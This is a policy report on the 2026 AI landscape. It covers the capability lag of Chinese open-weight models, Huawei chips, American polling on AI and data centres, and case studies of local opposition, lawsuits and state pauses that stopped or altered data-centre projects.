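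Restrictions imposed in the autumn can't have produced a nine-month lag already, because a lag can grow by at most one day per day. Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September. Even if open-weight models had stopped improving that month, they would have been only a little over seven months behind in early December, and Moonshot published a better open-weight model in November.

The lag could eventually reach nine months, but only if far less knowledge reached the follower. In the simplified race in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the lag settles at 1/δ months, where δ is the fraction of the gap that spreading knowledge closes each month. A lag of 4.4 months implies a δ of about 0.23, while a lag of nine months implies 0.11. Restrictions would have to cut the flow of knowledge roughly in half, and the lag would then grow slowly, to 5.7 months after a quarter and 7.8 after a year. The model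 ignores the follower's own research, so it probably overstates the effect of cutting off distillation and is of little use for estimating how a chip shortage would affect that research.

The best evidence so far that enforcement has slowed Chinese developers concerns distillation, and it consists of a few anonymous accounts and Anthropic's own measurements. The chip rule is too new to have affected any benchmark scores. If it works, the first signs should appear in the release dates and scores of models trained in the first half of 2027.

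### Huawei's chips as a substitute

Restricting American chips could also encourage China to make better ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

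This comparison covers two sites, not each country's total, and it can't be used to determine what Chinese companies would have built without the controls. They would presumably have bought far more from Nvidia, but Chinese policy also contributed to the shortage. In August 2025 Beijing warned companies against buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules (Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025)).

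DeepSeek's experience shows that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's more easily for running models than for training them. Officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips, but in 2025 it failed to train a new model on them and had to delay the release. By December 2026, DeepSeek reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The company is also moving its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's.

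Serving a finished model is easier than training one. A provider can spread users' requests over many separate groups of chips, whereas training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for months with few interruptions. DeepSeek's progress therefore shows that Huawei can replace Nvidia for part of the work. Serving models on Huawei chips may still help with training, because it frees Nvidia chips for other uses.

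Huawei's next generation of chips won't quickly close the gap with Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion operations a second in the 4-bit arithmetic used to run models, and Nvidia's Rubin at 50 quadrillion. Rubin has only twice as much memory, though, and memory often limits how fast a chip can answer users. China could make up for slower chips by using more of them and drawing on cheap electricity, if Huawei could produce enough. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, and a leading model trained on Chinese chips would be the clearest sign that the controls had helped to create a competitor.

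## Surveys and usage data: what people say about AI and how much they use it

The developers and smugglers in the enforcement records wanted more AI than the rules allowed. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, yet about half of them use a chatbot. Polls and usage counts can each mislead about public support for restriction, because people can dislike a technology they use every day and use one they never chose.

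### Concern and the pace of development

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% in summer 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Because Pew recruits its panel at random, it can calculate a margin of error, which was 1.8 points in June 2026.

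By this measure the events of 2026 changed very little, although Pew ran the June survey while Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline. But *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from Gallup and Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. This almost reversed a fall from 40% in 2023. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%.

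Polls have found that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In a February Pew survey, 63% thought so and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). A May poll by The Economist and YouGov found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

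Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64%, measured seven months apart, are not comparable. In Pew's survey 16% of people were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll (99%) picked one of its three answers. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% chose "too quickly" in Pew's survey and 65% did in AP-NORC's. AP-NORC also asked only about AI in the United States. The polls show that a majority thinks AI is moving too fast, but not whether that majority grew or shrank during 2026.

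CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans in a September poll wanted to slow AI development but not end it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Nearly a third were unsure or did not answer.

Survey respondents can approve of a slowdown without giving anything up. Their answers might change if it meant losing a tool they rely on, as happened to some people under the June restrictions. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a start-up that makes AI music tools, told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that he realised only when Fable 5 disappeared that it was "almost like a drug". He is an unusually keen user and his reaction can't stand for the public's, but opinion polls leave out this kind of evidence.

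### Support for regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Between February and March, 65% answered "too little" (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026)). In the next survey, from mid-June to mid-July, 68% did, including 58% of Republicans (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026)). The difference is within the margin of error. The second survey began four days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the most forceful action any American government had taken against an AI model. The letter did not noticeably reduce the share who wanted more regulation, though many respondents may not have heard of it.

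People who answer "too little" may also want different things, such as a licensing agency, protection from layoffs or a law against fake videos. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Both supporters of licensing and people who want only safety tests could cite the first result.

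Gallup asked about more specific policies in research with SCSP, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Majorities supported government regulation, shared rules among companies and independent expert testing. OpenAI's blueprint and Senator Warner's bill would require tests, but neither would limit a model to approved users. Support for testing is therefore little evidence of whether people support limiting powerful models to approved organisations.

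Licensing requires someone to decide who gets access, and most Americans distrust the likely candidates, government and business. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, only 27% trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly. Many of the people who want more regulation must therefore doubt that the government would do it well. Opponents of licensing can cite this distrust as easily as supporters can cite the demand for rules.

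### Data centres and the effect of wording

Polls on data centres show most clearly how a question's form changes its result. In March, Gallup found that 71% of adults opposed building an AI data centre in their local area and 27% favoured it, according to Fortune (2026). By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. At almost the same time, Annenberg found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area.

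Most of that 22-point gap seems to come from the answer options. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and 30% did. In Gallup's survey, 98% of the sample chose one of its two answers. Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's. Gallup also specified an AI data centre, but that seems to have made little difference.

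Annenberg then repeated its question, and opposition to data centres rose from 49% to 61% while support fell from 21% to 14%. Because the wording stayed the same, this is good evidence of a real change. The same people's views of AI's effect on the country hardly moved, which suggests that something about the data centres themselves, such as their effect on electricity bills, drove the change. CBS polling earlier in the year found worries about the environment and local resources (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)).

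By October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found 72% opposed to a data centre in their community and 66% opposed to building more anywhere in the United States, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Because the gap is only six points, a small part of the opposition fits the explanation developers often give, which attributes local resistance to people who want a project's benefits but want it built elsewhere. The same poll found 78% opposed in rural areas and 69% in cities.

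| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned or more excited? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally both |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | 17–23 February | 5,119 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% right pace, 16% not sure |
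| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |
| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos) | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much, 22% right amount |
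| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Would you oppose or support new data centres in your area? | 61% oppose, 14% support, 25% neither |
| The Pulse of NH (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Would you support or oppose a new data centre in your community? | 72% oppose |

### Forced choices and sponsors

When Reuters/Ipsos asked which was more important for the United States, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

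AP-NORC instead had people rate each goal separately, and a little under half rated competing with China extremely or very important. So roughly twice as many people care about the race as the forced choice suggests, but they choose safety when they can have only one. The forced choice is still a fair question, because politicians face something closer to it than to separate ratings. But it doesn't show that three-quarters of the public is indifferent to China.

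*What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes a POLITICO poll in which views of data centres swung when the pollsters associated the projects with President Trump. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports that the most appealing approach to building more data centres was one that protects consumers from high costs and environmental damage. A company could use this finding to improve its projects or only its advertising.

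Advocacy groups can influence poll results by choosing the questions and which answers to publicise. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules, selected which results to publicise in a 2026 memo. Public Citizen (2026) reports that 76% of voters prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". If the pollsters worded the question that way, they gave respondents an argument for one side. The memo also includes an older poll, from August 2023, in which 72% preferred to slow AI down. YouGov conducted that poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation.

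That 72% is still in line with other polls. Excluding unsure respondents, 81% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought a slowdown would be good, and neither Reuters nor Ipsos campaigns on AI. Fox News, whose opinion hosts are mostly friendly to a president who opposes robust regulation, reported that nearly 8 in 10 voters thought it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI rules (Fox News). The answer options offered explain much more of the result than the sponsors' preferences do.

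Agree-or-disagree questions also inflate measured support, since some people agree with almost any reasonable statement. In January 2026, 72% agreed that the government should act to prevent job losses from AI, up from 43% in April 2023, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*. A general habit of agreeing can't explain a 29-point rise on the same question, so the trend is more informative than the level.

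### How many people vote on AI

Political scientists distinguish between what someone thinks about an issue (their attitude) and how much it matters to them compared with other issues (its salience). A politician can safely ignore a majority view if the people who hold it won't change their vote over it.

Polls that ask about AI by name produce high estimates of its importance to voters. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters call it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Few voters would call a plan to protect jobs unimportant. In the November midterm elections, over half of voters told CBS News (2026) that data centres were a major factor in their vote, but roughly nine in ten said the same about government corruption, and about as many about the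 cost of living.

AI ranked low when voters had to pick one issue. *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (PBS News, 2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy. The remaining 3 in 10 chose immigration, health care, the Iran war, AI or another issue. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. Economic topics led with 29%, and about half of those answers concerned the cost of living.

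Polling by David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, ranks AI higher than other polls do. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI is a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This doesn't contradict the other polls, because an issue can rank above abortion and still be far below prices. Also, a voter who fears that a data centre will raise their electricity bill, or that software will take their job, may well answer "the economy" rather than AI.

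There is less evidence on the salience of AI outside the United States. Gallup asked adults in 107 countries and areas to name their country's most pressing problem, and the main answers concerned the economy, work, governance and safety (*The World's Most Important Problem*, 2026). Here too, answers about work may include worries about AI.

The exit polls also show that people can oppose data centres without changing their vote. Most Republicans told CBS that they opposed a data centre in their area, but most voted for Republican candidates even though the Republican president strongly supports building them. Voters who opposed data centres mostly backed Democrats, but many would have done so anyway, and an exit poll can't distinguish them from those who chose Democrats because of the issue.

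Voters also have trouble telling the parties apart on AI. In the summer, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy, according to Pew Research Center (2026). AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Someone who cares a great deal about AI but sees no difference between the candidates on it will have to vote on other issues. If one party adopted a distinctive position, AI could decide more votes even if no one's opinion of it changed.

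### How many people use AI

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, which makes AI one of the most widely used technologies in the world. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. About a quarter used them daily. Pew changed the question between those surveys, so the exact increase is uncertain, but the share using ChatGPT has risen in every survey since 2023.

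NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that personal use of AI rose from 36% to 50% among people aged 60 and over between April and November 2025, and from 54% to 73% among adults under 30. NORC interviewed about 1,100 to 1,250 adults each time, so each age group contained only a few hundred people and the figures could easily be several points off.

People can misreport how much they use AI, partly because they don't agree on what counts as using it. Harbath reports that 53% of voters use an AI tool at least once a week, a higher share than the adults in Pew's survey who ever use a chatbot. In Annenberg's two surveys, the share who had used AI at least a few times in the past month fell from 67% to 59% between spring and summer. No other figure here suggests that Americans were giving up AI, and the drop may reflect how respondents understood the question.

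Gottfried and colleagues report that 38% of employed adults use chatbots at work. The share of firms that use them is harder to measure, because a company can buy a system that few of its employees open, and employees can use chatbots that the company never approved. A Gartner survey cited by Gomes suggests that such unapproved use happens. Surveys of workers and managers could therefore give different but accurate answers for the same office.

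Figures on workplace use are also weak evidence of consent. An employee may use a chatbot because the company expects it or because colleagues who use one have set a faster pace. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears that self-driving trucks will replace him, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

Consumer products can impose AI on people as well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots. At least 11% of adults must read the summaries without using a chatbot, and probably many of them never asked for an AI answer. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read one. Someone using an ordinary search engine would find it hard to avoid AI.

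### Whether people who distrust AI use it less

Over time, use and concern have not moved against each other. Pew has measured both every year since 2023, in separate surveys.

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

The share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled while concern about AI stayed the same, which suggests that familiarity does not reliably reduce concern and that concern does not reliably keep people from using AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes use rising while opinions became more negative, and Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found majority opposition to data centres alongside more regular use of AI tools.

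Among individuals, though, Annenberg found that people who used AI more were less likely to expect it to have a negative effect on the country. Of those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected a negative effect, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of those who used it many times or almost every day. The difference held after Annenberg controlled for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. How much people had heard about AI made no difference once Annenberg controlled for use.

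People who distrust AI use it less, but the survey doesn't show why. Using AI may make people more optimistic about it, or optimists may be more likely to try it. Probably both happen. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they started using AI, or give access to some people at random.

The link between using AI and viewing it favorably is also far from complete. About 34% of adults were heavy users in Annenberg's summer survey, and 29% of those expected a negative effect, so roughly one adult in ten uses AI heavily and thinks it will be bad for the country. Young adults as a group also combine higher use with more pessimism. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

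One explanation is that people judge AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on everyone else. In the ABC poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally. At least 7% of the public must hold both views, and the true share is probably much larger. The fact that these people use AI is not evidence that they oppose restrictions, since they might reasonably vote for limits while continuing to use it, just as a commuter can drive to work and support a tax on traffic.

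People who use AI oppose nearby data centres almost as often as people who do not. Annenberg found that 64% of non-users opposed having a data centre nearby, as did 60% of both light and heavy users. These figures do not support any company's expectation that wider use of its products will make building permits easier to get.

### The spread of open-weight models

Consumers mostly use hosted services. Of the chatbots Pew asked about, ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 44% of adults, followed by Google's Gemini at 24%. Only 6% used Anthropic's Claude. Open-weight models have spread among developers and companies instead.

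Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June. Dawn's article is about how the government's June restrictions increased interest in open models, but those restrictions began on 12 June and can't explain any earlier decline. The January and June figures alone don't show when the share fell. Dawn also gives an older reason for the decline, which is that closed models kept getting more expensive.

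A company's traffic can also grow while its share falls. If OpenRouter's total traffic rose by more than two-thirds between January and June, the three companies handled more traffic in June than in January despite their smaller share. Google fits this pattern later in the year. According to Mozilla, Google had received the most requests on the platform for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August. Google's requests had roughly tripled in a year, while DeepSeek's had grown more than twelvefold.

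In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. These figures are much weaker evidence about the wider market than about OpenRouter. Developers use OpenRouter to switch easily between models and compare prices, so they are presumably more willing than most to try a cheap new one. The figures also leave out users such as a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

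Requests through OpenRouter also measure adoption, not how many people hold a model's weights. Download counts don't reliably measure that either, because one company can download a file once and serve thousands of employees from it, while automated software can download the same file every day. Neither number measures how many people could keep using a model if governments tried to withdraw it.

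Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, surveyed developers with the research firm SlashData and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. If half of developers already use both, many would have a substitute in place after a sudden restriction on closed models. Similarly, Dawn quotes Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, as saying that large companies no longer buy from only one supplier.

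Mozilla found that open models reach finished products or services 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers most often complained about the cost of infrastructure (27%) and about security, privacy or compliance (26%). Only 17% complained about poor model performance. Mozilla supports open models, which makes this unfavorable finding more credible. The finding also suggests that the capability lag understates how long an average company would need to replace a closed model, because a company may have access to a good enough open model but lack the staff to run it.

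The Republican chairs of two House committees reported on 20 November that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These examples don't show how many other companies use the models or how much these three depend on them. The chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years. If that is right, the limits on buyers that they recommend will become harder for companies to meet the longer Congress waits.

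## Case reports: where public opposition stopped or changed AI projects

A data centre needs a site, environmental permits and a supply of electricity before it can open, and opponents can object when developers seek them. Since 2024, opponents have used planning meetings, lawsuits and ballots to stop dozens of projects in the United States. People who oppose other uses of AI have fewer opportunities to intervene. Developers also abandon projects for lack of power, money or customers, so any project that was cancelled after public opposition might have been abandoned anyway.

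### Counting blocked data centres

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security company 10a Labs. Its staff search local news, government filings, petitions and social media for disputes. Its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025) defines a project as blocked if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. A project is delayed if opposition has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval.

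The tracker's latest count covers April to June 2026, when opposition blocked or delayed 45 data center projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). That was down from at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which describes a lasting change rather than a temporary spike. One lower quarter doesn't refute that, and two other trackers reported many cancellations over the summer. Relae counted 16 between July and September, up from seven a year earlier, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Heatmap, an energy news organisation, put the value of cancellations in the same three months at about $130 billion, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion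 in 2026* (2026).

| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | May 2024 to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Tom's Hardware, on Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| McLaren, on Relae | July to September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
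| Random Lengths News, on Heatmap | July to September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |

Heatmap and Relae both count cancellations, but Heatmap's dollar total for the summer is twice Relae's. The dollar figures are rough because only about 60% of projects disclose a planned investment and a few very large ones can dominate a total. Data Center Watch also adds delays to cancellations, so its totals overstate how many projects were stopped for good. Of the 48 projects it counted for 2025, 17 were only delayed, according to Industrial Info Resources (2026).

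10a Labs sells risk analysis to AI companies, so readers might suspect it of exaggerating a risk. Miquel Vila, who writes the reports, told WIRED that the tracker is separate from the company's main work and that no client pays for it. In the same article, reprinted by Mother Jones as *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025), he conceded that a construction boom would produce more disputes even if communities were no more hostile than before.

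### What would have happened anyway

Data Center Watch warns against blaming delays on opposition alone, since power supply, regulation and the market also matter. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites an estimate that half the projects due to open in 2026 may be late, and names trouble getting electricity as a big reason alongside resistance. Heatmap's data suggest that about half of the projects that met a local backlash this year were cancelled. Heatmap's summary doesn't give the cancellation rate for unopposed projects, which is needed to judge how much difference opposition made.

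*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study for the consultancy Carbon Direct, found 46 projects that stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026 and whose outcome the public record ties to opposition. The developer withdrew before a formal vote in 20 of them, and a board or council refused permission in only seven. Because the study included only projects that stopped or stalled, it can't show how often opposition fails.

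Withdrawals are the hardest outcome to interpret. Google withdrew a data centre proposal in Indianapolis minutes before the council's decisive vote. This let it reapply after three months, whereas a refusal would have made it wait a year.

The evidence that opposition changed the outcome is much clearer in Peculiar, a town in Missouri. In April 2024 its board of aldermen voted six to none to rezone land for a $1.5 billion data centre. Residents then organised against it, angered partly by a secrecy agreement between the developer, the town and an unnamed customer. Six months after the first vote, the board unanimously removed data centres from the town's zoning code. Neither the officials nor the site had changed, so the residents' campaign is the obvious explanation.

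Stopping a project in one place may only move it. In 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan in Arizona, and a few months later it announced a similar one nearby, this time with the mayor's support. The tracker Data Center Watch counts a replacement on a nearby site as a separate project, so the withdrawn plan still made up $14 billion of the $18 billion that its first report listed as blocked outright.

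Two Wisconsin cases show how hard it can be to tell whether a developer has moved a project or had other plans all along. Cloverleaf Infrastructure gave up on the towns of Carlton and Greenleaf after local objections, but said it was still looking in the same part of the state (Dunlap, *Kewaunee County Town Staves off interest from Data Center Developers*, 2026). Stonebridge dropped a $10 billion data center proposal after a town chair insisted on discussing it in a public meeting. It has since pushed ahead with sites in Pennsylvania and Florida, according to Urban Milwaukee's *$10 Billion Data Center Proposal in Central Wisconsin Dropped* (2026). Stonebridge hasn't explained its decision, and it might have pursued the other sites anyway.

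Communities that refuse data centres may also differ from those that end up with them. Gutierrez found that host communities in the 46 cases were close to the national median in income and race. Only four met the federal threshold for a high concentration of people of colour, and only two met the one for low incomes. Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, argues that refused projects go "wherever saying no isn't an option". Gutierrez's data fit that claim but can't confirm it, because they cover only the fights that residents won. Poorer communities might be rare in the data because they lost their fights, or because developers proposed fewer projects there.

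Opposition sometimes changes a project without stopping it. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million plan in Virginia and came back with a single-storey building on the same site, further from people's homes and with about two-thirds less floor space. Tom's Hardware reports that Virginia eventually made large technology companies pay for transmission lines that serve only their projects, after residents' bills rose, and that other regions are adopting similar rules. These rules don't reduce a data centre's computing power.

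### State pauses and local votes

On 14 July, New York became the first state to pause new large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order halts environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that draw 50 megawatts (MW) or more, while the state writes rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Applications for 39 very large data centres were pending. But Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reports that New York and New Jersey together had 657 MW in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia. A developer that can build elsewhere in the country loses little by avoiding New York for a year.

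Maine nearly acted first. In April its legislature passed a ban on data centres above 20 MW until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She supported a temporary pause but objected that the bill did not exempt a $550 million project on the site of a closed mill in Jay, a town that wanted it (Office of Governor Janet Mills, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). The House then voted 72 to 65 to override her, about 20 votes short of the two-thirds it needed (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*). One town's support for a project therefore helped defeat a restriction that a majority of the legislature had backed.

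Texas matters far more to the industry. When Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections on 3 August, the state's grid operator was tracking more than 400 gigawatts of proposed data centres, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" less than a year earlier. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

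*Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that advocacy groups found in October that construction permits were still going through the agency's automated system despite the pause. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and went back to paper forms. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would drop the pause right after the vote. His office cleared the agency to resume permitting on 13 November, before the grid operator had published its findings. One of the first new permits went to a gas plant for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

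The pause on permits lasted about eight weeks. Given his record, Abbott would probably not have ordered it without rural anger and a close election, so voters did change his policy, but only while he needed their votes. Hinojosa has promised her own moratorium, but she does not take office until 19 January, and most new Texas laws would not take effect before September 2027.

On 3 November, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and in 40 of them the result favoured restriction, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. Other trackers give totals of up to 47, probably because they disagree about what counts as a data-centre measure. Few were complete bans, but Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that the Ohio cities of Urbana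 and Hubbard passed bans with 76% and 77% of the vote. The most common kind caps electricity demand, typically at 25 MW, which allows ordinary data centres but excludes the huge ones that AI companies want. Other measures are temporary pauses, some lasting only 180 days.

State law in many cases protects projects already approved, so these votes mostly affect future proposals. Some places have acted before a developer has shown interest. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), Independence County in Arkansas adopted a pause through 2031 with no specific project before it. Such rules may steer developers elsewhere, but nobody can count the proposals they deter.

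### Lawsuits

Residents have also won in court. The Digital Gateway would have put 37 data centres beside the Manassas battlefield in Virginia. Homeowners and a battlefield preservation trust sued, and the last developer gave up in July 2026, five years after the project began, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus* (2026).

Data Center Frontier's *When Buildability Breaks* (2026) explains that the rezoning was void because the county had published its newspaper notices at the wrong intervals and held the public hearing too soon after the last one. The ruling did not concern the merits of data centres, and the developers would probably have kept their approval if officials had followed the notice rules. But nobody would have enforced those rules without the lawsuit, and the years of litigation were themselves costly. Other counties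 can avoid the same result by publishing their notices on time.

Opponents of an Amazon data centre in Warrenton, also in Virginia, used both a lawsuit and an election. The town council approved the project by four votes to three in 2023. The next year, voters removed all four members who had voted for it. The new council reversed the approval, and a court later ruled the permit illegal.

Local opposition doesn't always stop a project. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that developers have begun suing over local refusals and have won some cases. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents voted against it, according to Fortune (2026).

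In November 2026 Public Citizen and other groups filed a much more ambitious suit, seeking to halt the development of frontier models altogether, including their training, which zoning boards cannot regulate. But the Virginia plaintiffs won because a county had broken a specific rule in granting an approval. No American law requires approval to train a model, so the new plaintiffs have no permit to challenge and must persuade a court to forbid something that the legislature has not regulated.

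### Schools, workplaces and customers

Public institutions can refuse AI on their own. In September 2026 New York City barred elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, which produces text and images, and Los Angeles barred all students. Without the bans, individual teachers would have decided, and some already forbade chatbots. School districts choose their own software and control their own devices and networks, so they can remove chatbots from lessons almost at once. They can't remove them from students' phones, so the effect on learning depends on how much use moves from the classroom to the home, which records from school accounts can't measure.

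Workers can use contracts to limit how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023. Before the strike, according to the union, the studios had offered only annual meetings to discuss the technology. The resulting agreement bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. It covers only writers who work for companies that signed it, and everyone else remains free to generate scripts.

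Unions don't all oppose AI. The head of the United Association, which represents plumbers and pipefitters, condemned New York's pause because it "kills good-paying union jobs", Inside Climate News reported. His members build data centres, so their interests differ from those of screenwriters, who compete with AI.

Opposition from customers has had the smallest visible effect. A boycott has to be large to be noticeable when use is rising, and the share of American adults who have used ChatGPT rose by ten percentage points in the year to 2026. When a person gives up a chatbot, the developer keeps its other customers and every model it has already trained.

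### The midterm elections

Opponents of data centres did well in November, and their allies credit the issue. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an analysis by the advocacy group More Perfect Union, count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had backed a national moratorium on them, 17 of whom took a seat from the other party. They don't count the candidates who backed one and lost, so their analysis can't show whether the position helped. Democrats also gained seats across the country that year, which may explain some of the wins.

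The result of Ohio's Senate race is also hard to attribute to opposition to data centers. The Democrat Sherrod Brown called the incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points in a state that President Trump had carried three times. But Brown was a well-known former senator, and Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University advised caution in interpreting the result, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Before the election, Data Center Watch had found little evidence that the issue consistently decides races.

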